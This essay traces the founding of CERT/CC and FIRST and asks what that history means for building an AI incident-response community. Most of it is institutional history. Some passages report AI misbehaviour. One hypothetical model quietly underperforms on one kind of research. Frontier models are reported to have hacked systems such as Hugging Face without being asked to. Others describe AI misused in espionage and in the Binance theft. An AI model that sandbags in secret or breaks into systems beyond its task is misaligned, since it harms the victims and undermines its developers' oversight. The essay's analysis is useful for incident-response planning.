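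Because FIRST had no legal existence, it couldn't easily sign a contract, employ people or own a computer, so NIST took on these tasks as its secretariat. The steering committee chose the secretariat by a two-thirds vote, and could have picked another member or an outside group. The secretariat's duties were to organize meetings and workshops, keep members' profiles up to date, distribute information and advise teams that wanted to join, but it had no power to direct the response to an incident.

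NIST had a larger part in FIRST than these duties suggest. In 1993 Steinauer chaired the steering committee as well as running the secretariat. The forum's public computer also seems to have been NIST's. The IP address that FIRST (1993) gave for it in an August 1993 notice was the one Wack had given for NIST's own security server two years earlier.

NIST was a reasonable choice to run the secretariat. It had helped organize the early workshops, and it was neither a military nor an intelligence agency. According to Pethia, DARPA had worked with NIST to create the forum. If the center in Pittsburgh had run both the secretariat and the best-known team, the change of name would have achieved very little.

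The members limited the power of any one person. No one could chair the steering committee for more than two one-year terms in a row. Half of its ten seats came up for election every year, and each member team had one vote, regardless of size. To stagger the terms, five of the original eleven representatives, chosen by lot, were to stay until the second general meeting, and the other six until the first.

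Other details show the rules' American origins. Members conducted all their business in English and ran the general meeting by Robert's Rules of Order, an American manual of parliamentary procedure. The definition of an incident included events that led to "fraud, waste, or abuse", a phrase common in US government audits.

### From 11 teams to 59

By March 1993, FIRST had 21 member teams and five liaisons. Two of the founders, the Army's team and NASA's SPAN team, were no longer listed, and NIST did not explain why in its announcement. The twelve newcomers included six companies. Two of them, DEC and Sun Microsystems, were among the manufacturers missing in 1990, and their teams served users of their own products. The others were Motorola, Sprint, TRW and Unisys. Purdue University also joined, as did a second team from the Defense Department.

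The other four newcomers were European teams from the British government, the University of Karlsruhe in Germany, the Dutch research network, and the Nordic research network NORDUnet, whose team was Danish. With SPAN-France, they brought the number of foreign teams to five. FIRST still had no members from Asia or Canada.

The next detailed figures are for September 1996. Slayton and Clarke reconstructed the membership at that date from archived copies of FIRST's website. The table's 1993 figure for companies is a count from NIST's list.

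| | Founding, 1990 | March 1993 | September 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member teams | 11 | 21 | 59 |
| From the US | 10 | 16 | 42 |
| From other countries | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Commercial teams | 0 | 6 | 23 |
| Commercial share | 0% | 29% | 39% |

Of the 17 foreign teams in FIRST in 1996, 13 were European, two Australian, one Israeli and one Mexican. FIRST was growing quickly abroad and almost as quickly in the United States, so the American share of teams fell only slightly, from 76 percent in 1993 to 71 percent in 1996.

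Commercial teams changed the makeup of FIRST. In 1990 every member worked for a government or a research organization. By 1996 companies were the largest group, ahead of civilian government at 27 percent and education and research at 25 percent. The armed forces, which had supplied four of the eleven founders, made up less than 9 percent.

This growth put some strain on the rules. Changing the framework required approval from two-thirds of all members' representatives, which meant eight teams in 1990. If the same rule still applied in September 1996, it would have meant 40, and some teams would have missed the meeting. By 2009, only the votes of members present at a meeting with a quorum counted.

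### Whether trust could survive growth

The founders' rules worked best among people who knew one another. A team that restricted a message to members had to trust every other member to respect the restriction, because the worst penalty was expulsion and the team might never find out who had leaked it. Eleven teams form 55 pairs, so someone in each team could quite possibly know someone in every other. That is harder with 59 teams, which form 1,711 pairs.

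Members tried to get to know one another in person. While van Wyk was working for a Defense Department response team, he organized the first of a series of closed technical meetings. People spoke more openly there than at the annual conference, and they usually went out to a restaurant together in the evening. Van Wyk thought these occasions slowly built trust. But most attendees lived nearby, so the meetings did less to connect teams on different continents.

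At its annual meeting in Santa Clara in July 1996, FIRST set up a task force to consider its future. Seven of the task force's eleven members were American, three were European and one was Mexican. In its April 1997 progress report, quoted by Slayton and Clarke, the task force expected more and more activities, especially commercial ones, to depend on networks, and many of the new users to know very little about security. It predicted that government and academic teams would not be able to help them all, so companies would sell incident response as a service, often as part of a larger package.

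The task force considered cooperation the most important outside support a response team needed, since an incident almost always affected the users of several teams. It also saw that commercial teams might find cooperation difficult, because they competed with one another and might have promised their customers strict confidentiality. Under the founders' rules, such a team could receive every warning the others sent and still have good reasons to offer little in return.

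The fear of commercial teams seems to have faded as some of the early responders moved to private companies. Van Wyk, Kossakowski and Don Stikvoort, a co-founder of the Dutch research network's team, all eventually did so and took their contacts with them.

The task force also worried about FIRST's size. It recalled that FIRST had begun as a small group whose members "developed a very 'trusted' relationship among themselves". It expected FIRST to become "a relatively open organization", in which maintaining that trust would be "a major challenge".

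## Which conditions made the founding possible

The usual account is that the Morris worm frightened a small, close community, which then built the institutions it lacked. That account contains at least six possible causes: a shock, few actors, a shared technical culture, a sponsor with money and authority, a host that was ready to start, and little commercial rivalry. The United States had some version of all six in November 1988, so the American founding alone can't show which ones mattered.

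Other cases can help show which conditions mattered. Two alarms before the worm led to no center, and the Defense Department's national center never opened. Denmark, Australia, Japan and Korea founded response teams in the 1990s under quite different conditions. These later teams are imperfect tests because their founders could copy the CERT Coordination Center and ask it for advice, while DARPA had no such model.

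### A shock

After a shock, a problem that officials had been able to put off becomes urgent, and for a few weeks money and permission are easier to get. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a "focusing event" as a sudden, uncommon event that does harm, or suggests greater harm to come, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. The Morris worm fits this definition fully, unlike an earlier attack on the same networks, which fits only part of it.

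Clifford Stoll, the astronomer who alerted network operators on the morning of the worm, worked at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California in 1986. That August, the laboratory's accounting program could not balance its books because someone had added a user account with no billing address. Soon after, the NCSC reported that someone from the laboratory had tried to break into one of its computers. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how the staff decided to let the intruder in and watch him. They attached printers to the incoming lines and recorded his keystrokes. Over ten months they saw him attack about 450 computers, most of them belonging to the military or defense contractors, and get into more than 30. To keep him connected long enough for a telephone trace, they invented files about missile defense research. He spent more than an hour reading them, and technicians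 traced him to a telephone in a German city.

In some ways these break-ins were more alarming than the worm. The intruder searched for words such as "nuclear" and "norad", and entered a computer that was controlling a medical experiment, where Stoll thought the intruder could have severely injured a patient. Yet the break-ins did not lead to a center. Most of the organizations Stoll approached saw that the problem was serious, but none had clear responsibility for it, and a common answer was "it's not our bailiwick". Police took little interest until someone could put a figure on the losses. In May 1988, six months before the worm, Stoll called for "a central clearinghouse" to receive reports of problems, analyze their importance and distribute trustworthy solutions, much the same job that DARPA later gave its center.

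Secrecy probably explains much of the difference. The intruder read other people's mail, so the laboratory told only a few trusted sites about him and kept the subject off the network. Hardly anyone else noticed him, so his victims, unlike the worm's, never all had the same problem in the same week. The worm also reached people who could pay for a remedy. According to the memorandum by Scherlis and Squires in the Department of Defense file, the worm was in DARPA's local network by about midnight on the first night, and DARPA needed 18 hours to get its machines running and reconnected.

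The hoax of May 1988 had the opposite weakness, because many people knew about it but it did no damage. People had some reason to be nervous about Friday, 13 May. *Computer Systems Under Siege* (The New York Times, 1988) reported that a virus that had spread in Israel contained a "time bomb" that would have erased stored files on that date. That day, *Unix virus strikes Murray Hill* (Merritt, 1988) passed on a rumor that a disgruntled Sun employee had planted a virus in the company's version of Unix and that it had devastated workstations at Bell Labs. Merritt denied any connection with "biocybernetic terrorists" and may have been joking. It is also unclear whether DARPA's staff had this rumor in mind, since they remembered one about a virus that had yet to strike. The scare gave DARPA a set of emergency procedures but did not lead it to create a team.

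Both episodes still helped prepare for the founding. The agenda for the 8 November review meeting listed Stoll and Scherlis among the speakers for a discussion of a "government malicious code information network", and the participants' first recommendation described the proposed center as a clearinghouse. At least one of these speakers had already published such ideas, and the worm drew attention to them.

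Much smaller incidents were enough to prompt founders in other countries. DKCERT, the Danish team, traces its origin to two young men who called themselves Jub Jub Bird and Sprocket. In 1989, using a couple of Amiga home computers and a PC, they broke into the network of UNI-C, Denmark's national computing center for research and education. That break-in did not lead to a response team. In December 1990 they tried to reach NASA's computers through Roskilde University, and the next month a NASA administrator told UNI-C that someone had tried to download a password file. The CERT Coordination Center, which had received a copy of the message, reported several other attempts from the same university. UNI-C and the police found the pair, and UNI-C set up a response team in the summer of 1991.

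DKCERT compares this case with the Morris worm, though it was much smaller. A complaint from a powerful foreign agency seems to have mattered more than the amount of damage, and UNI-C had the center in Pittsburgh as an example of a response team. Australia's universities faced similar pressure. In 1992, intruders used computers at three universities in and around Brisbane to attack government sites in the United States and Europe. NASA subsidized Australia's network connection, so the universities risked losing research money if they couldn't stop the attacks.

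Slayton and Clarke describe no attack that prompted Japan or Korea to form a team. Japan's team began in 1992 as a security working group among the country's Internet engineers and became a nonprofit organization with government money in 1996. Korea's government created its team in 1996 as part of a new information security agency, under a law meant to promote economic growth through the Internet. Both teams followed the American model. Europe's association of research networks recommended in 1992 that each member network form a team, and many did.

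A shock was not sufficient to produce a center, since the Berkeley intrusions did not lead to one, and once a model existed, a shock was not necessary either. The first center probably did need a shock, because by the summer of 1988 the United States already had DARPA, the SEI, expert programmers and a published proposal for a clearinghouse, yet no one founded a center until after the worm in November. Someone might have founded one a year or two later anyway, since help was also needed with ordinary break-ins. The center's first emergency after it opened was a break-in of this kind at a federal laboratory on the West Coast, which took ten days to sort out, according to Claims Journal.

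The shock also changed less than the founding suggests. Spafford recalled in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that his advisors had seen no future in applied security research, and that the worm suddenly made many people see the need for it. But in October 1989 Donn Seeley, a Utah programmer who had helped take the worm apart, told Garfinkel, "We've fixed the bugs and gone on our merry way as usual" (*Lax Security Lets Hackers Attack*, 1989). DARPA benefited from acting in the first few weeks.

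### Few actors

A small group has fewer people to persuade and fewer who can say no. The economist Mancur Olson also argued that small groups are better at supplying things that benefit everyone, because one member may gain so much from the result that it is worth paying the whole cost even if the others contribute nothing.

Scherlis and Squires counted at least 300 sites on the Internet of 1988, some with thousands of machines on local networks, so it was not a small group by ordinary standards. If all the sites had needed to agree on a center and share its cost, they probably would not have reached agreement before the next worm.

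Only DARPA and the SEI had to agree to create the center. DARPA was in the position Olson describes, because it depended heavily on the research network and could pay for a center by itself. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Australia, where three universities paid for a team that other universities could use, and most of the others began to contribute only after seeing it work.

The Defense Department's plan for a national center is the best test of this condition. It was a response to the same worm in the same month, and it had more senior supporters than DARPA's project. According to the department's draft press release, Secretary Frank Carlucci had authorized the measures. But the plan needed several agencies to cooperate, and it was still in the Secretary's office when DARPA's two-party agreement produced a working hotline.

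This comparison suggests that the number of organizations with a veto mattered much more than the number of sites or users. It is an imperfect comparison, because the national center also lacked a budget and the SEI center soon made the national center less urgent.

The forum needed more parties to agree, since eleven teams had to accept its rules. That was still a small group, and ten of the eleven depended on money from one government. Even so, no single member had a strong enough interest to pay for everything, and none did, but the founders kept the price of joining so low that they hardly needed one to. The forum's later growth to 59 teams shows that it could survive in a larger group, but is not evidence that 59 teams could have founded it.

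### A shared technical culture

People who work on the same kind of machine and have similar habits can quickly judge whether a stranger knows what he is talking about, so they need fewer formal rules. This fairly describes how programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue dealt with the worm, and it is the best-supported part of the usual story.

It explains the center less well, because most of the early staff were outsiders and callers had to trust an institution. In the mission statement quoted by Slayton and Clarke, the center promised "a reliable, trusted, 24 hour, single point of contact" before it had had time to earn that trust.

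Other evidence also suggests that the community was looser than people later remembered. In its covering memorandum for the review meeting, also in the Department of Defense file, the NCSC called the sharing of information there "unprecedented". It would have been unlikely to say so if government agencies and universities had always exchanged such information. Scherlis told Claims Journal that the network was growing and "the mutual trust that everybody enjoyed" was giving way to a world in which some people might do damage. On that view, DARPA needed a center because the old community could no longer look after the network by itself, which is nearly the reverse of the story that a tight community built one.

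The community is also part of the explanation. The center that DARPA and the SEI organized was small, and the expertise that made it useful came from the community's shared culture. Without the informal network of experts, the center's staff would have had few people to pass a hard problem to.

A center could also begin without roots in the research community. Slayton and Clarke contrast Japan's team, which grew out of that community, with Korea's, which was more of a government initiative. Both teams participated actively in international meetings and joined FIRST in 1998. If the research community's backing had been essential, the Korean team should have had a harder time, although two cases are very little evidence.

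The forum's founders did the same type of work, which included taking reports from worried system managers, keeping secrets and getting fixes out of manufacturers. This was evidently enough to make them want to compare notes, even though they did not share a technical culture in any strong sense. Some worked on Unix and others on VMS, and some served physicists while others served the Navy.

### A sponsor with money and authority

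A sponsor can help a new center by paying for it and by making other people cooperate, but only the money seems to have been essential.

Stoll's laboratory had no funding for a trace that lasted nearly a year, and he wrote that the staff were constantly tempted to drop it. During the trace they built alarms, learned to work with telephone companies and police on two continents, and kept a detailed logbook. This work could have been the start of a response team, but no sponsor was paying for one.

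Australia is a more complicated case because its team started without the obvious sponsor, the federal government. The three Brisbane universities, Queensland University of Technology, Griffith University and the University of Queensland, had worked together closely enough to help catch the intruders of 1992. After much talk of a national response team but no progress, they asked the government for money, and late that year it turned them down. The universities decided to start the team anyway and pay for it themselves, as AUSCERT's *Forming an Incident Response Team* (1995) describes. Staff spent February 1993 finding secure premises and writing crude software to track incidents, and on 8 March they announced the Security Emergency Response Team, or SERT.

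They could do this because a response team was cheap. In SERT's experience, one full-time technical person could comfortably take on one new incident a day while keeping 20 others open, and a team needed at least three full-time staff to be on call around the clock. The center in Pittsburgh had only five people in the middle of 1989. A few universities could pay the salaries of a group that size. The Australian team still needed a sponsor, but its case shows that the sponsor doesn't have to be a government.

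In AUSCERT's words, SERT "had no authority to act, it just existed", and convincing other universities that they needed it was hard and slow. SERT gained acceptance when most directors of the universities' computer centers put money into it. In April 1994, more than a year after opening, the team became AUSCERT and began to act with the authority of the national research network, under a formal contract.

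Other early teams were in the same position. In *CSIRT Basics for Policy-Makers*, Skierka, Morgus and colleagues (2015) found that most could only issue alerts and recommendations, and that their powers generally grew later. DARPA had authority over its own center, but this gave the center no power over the sites it advised. *CERT Press Release 8812* (1988), a copy of the announcement, stated that specific responses would follow DARPA policies. Korea's team, which had a law and a government agency behind it, came closest to having a sponsor with authority from the start, and it was set up eight years after the American one.

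The first center may even have been easier to found because it lacked authority. Site managers and manufacturers had little reason to oppose a hotline that could not tell them what to do. But the same lack of authority made it hard for the center to get managers to close known holes.

The forum received even less from a sponsor. NIST ran the secretariat, and each team's employer paid for its people and their travel. The forum still needed money, but agencies were already paying for everything its members brought to it.

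### A ready host

An existing host has offices, telephones, a payroll and contracts, so a sponsor can start work before settling anything else. DARPA probably could not have announced a center within five weeks of the worm if it had first had to create an institute.

Several other teams also started inside existing organizations. The National Research Council noted that the Energy Department could draw on an established group of computer security researchers at Livermore. UNI-C already ran the network that the Danish hackers had entered, and the new team started about half a year after NASA's complaint. In Australia, the universities started a team only a few months after the government's refusal.

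Japan took four years to get from a working group to a funded center. The center was a new organization, and Korea also put its team in a new agency. Both succeeded, so an existing host was not necessary. Japan's slower pace is consistent with a ready host saving time, but Japan also had less reason to hurry without a recent attack.

For a first host, freedom to act and acceptance by users seem to have mattered more than expertise, which the CERT Coordination Center could borrow. The NCSC had far more security expertise than the SEI, but it could not take charge of unclassified federal systems on its own, and university programmers had reasons to be wary of it because it was part of the NSA.

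DARPA's project had an existing host and needed only two parties to agree, while the national center had no existing host and needed agreement from more parties. Because the two differed in both ways, the comparison supports both the ready host and the small number of parties as explanations, but can't separate their effects.

### Little commercial rivalry

None of FIRST's eleven founders was a company. Companies that compete may hide their flaws, keep their customers' problems secret or refuse to help a rival, so the members of a forum that begins without them have less to lose by being frank. Skierka and colleagues also observe that in many countries the first teams appeared in universities and research networks, which did not sell security.

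This is plausible, and later experience gives it some support. AUSCERT's *Computer Emergency Response Teams in 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Cisco and other firms built teams in the early 2000s, and that their business models sometimes conflicted with open coordination. AUSCERT is still a nonprofit funded by its members' subscriptions, and it cites its independence from commercial owners as a reason for members to trust it.

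This history includes no case of competing companies trying and failing to found a response forum. Rivalry evidently did not stop companies from joining one that others had started. DEC and Sun, which competed for some of the same customers, both joined FIRST within a few years. Companies later became its largest group of members, and by 2025 it had more than 800 teams. It is unknown whether companies could have started FIRST themselves.

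The absence of manufacturers also hindered the founding group. Only manufacturers could repair much of the software that intruders were exploiting, so without them the group could share warnings more easily than it could get fixes. Still, the history of the national center suggests that divisions among government agencies may have been a bigger obstacle than rivalry among companies.

### The center and the forum had different causes

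The worm explains the founding of the CERT Coordination Center much better than it explains the founding of FIRST, although people often tell the two as one story. DARPA and the SEI reached their agreement to create the center twelve days after the worm, and the center's founders gave the worm as their reason.

FIRST was formed after the WANK worm, but that was a much smaller shock than the Morris worm, and a year passed before the founders came together. The WANK worm probably made the need for a federation easier to see and determined some of what its rules had to cover. But the idea of a federation was older than the WANK worm, so it is harder to argue that FIRST would not have formed without it.

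The forum also needed existing teams to join it, a condition that the list of six leaves out. In November 1988 there were none, and the most DARPA could do was start one. Two years later, eleven teams had their own users, staff and budgets, and they had met each other at workshops and during at least one emergency. They could found the forum slowly and with almost no money, whereas the center needed a sponsor that would pay at once.

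In the table, a condition is "strong" if both the documents and a comparison with another case support it, "moderate" if the documents support it but the comparisons are mixed or hard to interpret, and "weak" if it is plausible but has little evidence.

| Condition | Evidence for the center, 1988 | Evidence for the forum, 1990 | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shock | Strong | Moderate | Japan and Korea apparently needed none, though they had a model to copy |
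| Few organizations that had to agree | Moderate | Moderate | The national center also lacked a budget |
| A shared technical culture | Moderate | Weak | Most of the center's staff were outsiders, and the forum's members used different machines |
| A sponsor's money | Strong | Moderate | The forum had no budget of its own, though employers paid for its members |
| A sponsor's authority over users | Weak | Weak | The center and SERT both opened without any |
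| A ready host | Moderate | Moderate | Japan and Korea created new organizations |
| Little commercial rivalry | Weak | Weak | No known case of rivals trying to found a forum and failing |
| Teams already at work | Does not apply | Strong | True almost by definition |

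## Whether AI has had a comparable shock

The first response center probably would not have been founded without the Morris worm, so an AI incident community may need a similar shock. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or compromise causes harm or comes close to it. Many occurred in 2025 and 2026, but in none of them did a large number of institutions share a visible problem that was quickly solved. The closest event was a rush to repair websites in October 2026, which began with AI tools that were doing what their owners wanted.

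### What made the worm effective

The worm reached universities, government laboratories and military sites in a single night, and all of them had the same problem. A site with a copy could watch the worm run or take it apart, so it did not have to rely on anyone else's word that the danger was real.

The worm did limited harm, so most of the people involved were soon back at work and free to discuss what had gone wrong. When the review meeting opened six days after its release, the participants already knew that cooperation between sites had worked, and they could recommend organizing it better.

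These four features come from one case, and an event that lacks some of them can still lead to a response team, as the small break-ins in Denmark did. But they help explain why the worm had more effect than the intruder Stoll had followed two years earlier, whom few victims noticed.

### A flaw in most of the web

Volunteers maintain PHP, a programming language that runs about three-quarters of the websites whose language a tracking company can identify. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker take full control of a server. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, reported that every version from the past decade had at least one of the flaws.

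The Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments took some websites offline as a precaution, according to Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026). The Dutch cybersecurity agency took down its own site, and the operator of Wikipedia shut off some systems until it could patch them. Many sites had made a similar choice in 1988, but disconnecting then also cut them off from the fixes, while a manager in 2026 could take down a website and still read email.

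The emergency had most of the worm's features. Very many institutions had the same problem on the same day, and each could check which version of PHP its servers ran. The fix came out at once, but not for older versions. AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026), a Reuters story, cited data on 2.6 million servers, of which about 1.5 million reported running versions too old to have a fix. The harm is harder to judge. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted millions of attempted attacks within hours of the announcement, but that count doesn't measure how many succeeded.

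AI mattered in this case because it found the flaws. The security firm Calif discovered them with a language model on 1 August. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, found them separately with its own AI tool and models from Google and OpenAI. Wiz said the flaws had been in the code for decades, but that exploiting them took a chain of steps at the limit of what human researchers could manage.

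The PHP emergency was hardly an AI incident by the definition above until attackers joined in, probably with AI tools of their own. Unlike the worm, it did not expose a missing institution. Calif and Wiz coordinated with each other, with OpenAI and with PHP's developers for weeks before the announcement, and national cybersecurity agencies told website owners what to do. In November 1988 nobody had the job of giving such advice. The emergency gave people little reason to found a new center for AI, though it may persuade them that the existing system is too slow, since one of Amazon's decoy computers recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the announcement.

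### A busy month for responders

Security specialists call that month "Black October", a name that covers the PHP flaws, a record theft and a general rise in break-ins. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, and most reported a sharp increase. According to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), many put the rise between 30 and 100 percent, and Cisco's caseload was more than double its average for the year.

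Other firms saw less. Sophos and Huntress counted about as many incidents as in October 2025. Rapid7 counted 41 percent more, but no increase in severe ones. Global Rift noted that the industry had found no sign of a single coordinated campaign behind the rise. The responders therefore shared a workload, but their clients had no common problem that one fix could solve.

On 29 October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The loss was easy to see, and Binance soon said it had replaced 98 percent of the affected assets. But there was only one victim, and people still disagree about how much AI had to do with the theft.

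Binance said the attackers spent months getting in through sham interviews, a tampered developer tool and the company's own internal AI tools, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). A security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* thought only the use of the internal AI tools was new. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said the attackers had also used AI to study the company's source code, cutting months of work to a day. But the Atlantic Council, a research institute, saw "no public evidence" that the thieves had used AI tools to break in. Similar methods had worked in a $1.5 billion theft from another exchange in 2025.

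These accounts point to different remedies. If the attack succeeded because of the attackers' AI, developers should watch for misuse of their models. If it succeeded because of Binance's AI tools, companies should restrict what their AI tools can access. If neither mattered much, companies should train staff to recognize a fake interviewer. In 1988, the argument over whether the program was a worm or a virus didn't affect the remedy, and people on both sides installed the same patches.

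### Failures that one developer can see

Binance knew it had been robbed, but when an AI model fails inside the company that trained it, people outside may not know about it.

Suppose a developer's staff notice that a new model does worse work on one kind of research than on another. The model does not refuse the tasks or report any difficulty, so nothing looks wrong until someone compares the results.

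A customer with access to the model could run the same comparison, but would need a reason to try it. Only the developer could test versions of the model from earlier in its training to find out when the gap appeared, and even that might not reveal the cause.

Other developers would hear of the problem only if the company told them. System managers searched their own computers for copies of the worm, but these developers would have to design a similar test for their own models, and might well find nothing. The company's account could still be very useful to them as a warning about what might happen with their own models.

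Misuse of a model can be hidden from outsiders in a similar way. In November 2025 Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models), disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers had its AI do much of the work. Josh Brecheen, a subcommittee chair on the House Homeland Security Committee, said the attack showed that complex campaigns could now run with "little-to-no human intervention" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). Anthropic could see what the attackers asked its model to do. Each target could presumably see only a break-in on its own network, if it noticed one, and would have had no particular reason to connect it with AI or with the other targets.

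Logan Graham, Anthropic's witness at a hearing that December, said that capable attackers were already preparing for the next generation of models. He argued for detecting these attackers quickly and stopping them "within the model", according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. This is sensible advice, but only the company running the model can follow it.

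*AI Hacking Incidents (2026)*, a public database, gives some idea of how rarely two organizations describe the same event. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 reported attacks since the start of 2023 in which the attackers had used AI or credibly might have. Of these, 57 had been reported by two or more independent publishers and 201 by only one. The other 31 were known only through another incident database. The figures count reports rather than attacks, so they may reflect publicity as much as which organizations could observe each attack.

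Some failures inside AI companies have affected outsiders. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) describes a series of hacks over six months by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. In one case, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software. In many cases, nobody had asked the AI agent to break into anything.

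Among AI incidents in the strict sense, these hacks most resemble the worm. Several developers had the same kind of failure, and at least one outside organization was a victim. But the incidents were spread over half a year, and the owner of a hacked system would still need the developer's records to learn what the model had been trying to do.

People also disagree about the cause. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told Congress that such incidents originated with the people who had designed the test environments and issued the credentials. METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, partly blamed companies that had deliberately lowered their safeguards for testing. On that view, the remedy is to control tests more tightly. A company that thinks its models are too likely to break rules would instead have to change how it trains them, which takes longer.

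| Event | Many hit at once by the same problem | Visible to those affected | Limited harm | Remedy within days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, except for old versions |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | No, one company | The theft was, but AI's part is disputed | A very large loss, mostly replaced | No single remedy |
| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Separate targets of one campaign | AI's part was visible mainly to Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic could act on its own service |
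| Hacks by developers' own models, 2026 | Several developers, over six months | Partly | Unclear | Depends on the cause |

### Waiting for a disaster

History gives some support to the view that institutions wait for a shared shock before they organize. Stoll proposed a clearinghouse six months before the worm, and nobody built one. After a poor response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, international aid agencies adopted their present system, in which a lead agency is responsible for each sector, such as shelter or health. Before a disaster, preparation competes with problems that are already costing money, and the people who would pay for it can reasonably doubt that the danger is real.

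The House held a hearing on the espionage campaign about a month after Anthropic disclosed it. A year later, members were still divided over whether AI incidents called for new rules. At a hearing on 2 December 2026, Representative Eric Burlison said he wanted to know where existing laws fell short before Congress wrote more, as White reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. He also asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed by then.

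Burlison's second point is a good argument against writing detailed rules too early, but a weaker one against setting up a staffed telephone line and a list of experts. DARPA started with roughly that, and could change it from one month to the next.

Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, spoke at the same hearing in favor of acting sooner. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) used three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage to show what was wrong. In late 1988, an advocate of a response center needed only one example, the Morris worm, which everyone in the room already knew about. Leiserson also warned that incidents at private companies might become known only "in some soda straw way" unless the government implemented a law on reporting them. Several companies could then have the same problem without any of them finding out.

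### Preparing first

Japan and Korea founded response teams without an attack to prompt them, because they could copy an existing model. An AI incident community can do the same. Because it has a model to copy, which DARPA did not, it may not need a shock as strong as the Morris worm.

People have also recently acted on dangers before much damage occurred. Calif worked on a fix for the PHP flaws for more than eleven weeks before the public heard of them. In August 2026, two months before Black October, over a hundred technology companies signed an open letter calling for joint defense against AI-related attacks, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action* (2026). The signers included competitors such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

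The clearest case concerns cryptography, the methods that keep data secret and prove who sent it. On 2 December 2026 three US government bodies, including the NSA, said that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries affecting some systems now in use. The discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to newer encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) also reported that Anthropic had shown a related finding to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing it. At first only the developers could have known of these results, and they told others before anyone was harmed.

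Researchers can also create a shock through a controlled demonstration. In June 2026 a research group announced that it had built a prototype worm driven by a freely available AI model and run it in an isolated environment. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not take part, called the work a "wake-up call" and said it was a reason to develop countermeasures sooner. In *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, Mogensen (2026) quoted the researchers as saying that the world was not prepared for such a threat.

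A demonstration like this can show that something is possible, and other researchers can examine it without having been attacked, but it disrupts nobody's work. The virus hoax of May 1988 also disrupted nobody's work, and it left DARPA with some emergency procedures but no team. Warnings seem to lead readily to patches, official advice and joint statements. A permanent center is harder to establish because somebody has to keep paying the staff after people stop thinking about the warning.

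### A shock too large or too unclear

The worm was large enough to frighten people, but a few dozen programmers could still defeat it in two days. An AI shock might not be of that size, so people who are content to wait for one are also assuming that it will be useful.

October 2026 gave a hint of what a larger shock might be like. The Israeli response firm Sygnia said that on 29 October it turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. One American company that agreed to pay a ransom could not do so at first because the criminals replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." The specialists most useful for founding a center for AI incidents would also be the busiest in an emergency, and after a much bigger emergency they would have little time for a review meeting the following week.

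Heavy losses would also bring lawsuits. Companies that expected to be sued would probably share less information with one another, and governments might go straight to compulsory rules or emergency powers. That might be the right response to a catastrophe, but it would have little in common with a voluntary center that had five staff and could only give advice.

An incident can also fail to act as a shock because people cannot tell what happened. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. If an AI system had caused an outage like that, the first reports would have looked much the same, and investigators might have needed weeks to find AI's part in it. Canada's government was in a similar position at the end of November 2026. It had detected what it called apparent AI-enabled activity on its networks over several weeks,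 but did not say who was responsible or what data they had taken.

The cryptography warning also caused confusion, even though the agencies had time to choose their words. The headline of Tangermann's Futurism article (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went well beyond the official statements. In its guidance, the NSA did not say that anyone had broken the methods it told operators to remove. But the agencies also did not say what the companies had discovered, so readers could not check the headline.

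Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks people greatly overestimate AI's part in attacks. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he pointed out that fast automatic attacks are much older than today's AI. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled its number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. He also recalled PromptLock, which security companies and the press discussed for weeks as the first AI-powered ransomware. It turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

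Hutchins wrote this in early September, before Black October, and his view that most attackers were not yet using generative AI may already be out of date. In the *AI Hacking Incidents* database, AI carried out part of the attack itself in 79 of the 177 cases reported for 2026, compared with 13 of 80 for 2025. But his warning about publicity still holds. If the press labels too many ordinary attacks as AI attacks, officials may start to ignore such reports, or may set up a center for AI incidents whose staff mostly handle cases of stolen passwords.

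## How many actors an AI incident community would have and what they share

Eleven teams founded FIRST in 1990. A community for AI incidents could start with a similar number, but most of its founders would be competing companies, and several might be Chinese.

### Counting the likely founders

Few companies train the most capable models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the five largest frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, all of them American. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* counts six leading firms in China. Amazon and Microsoft would probably belong to an AI incident community too, because they rent out computers on which other organizations run models, and they might notice an attack before the model's developer did.

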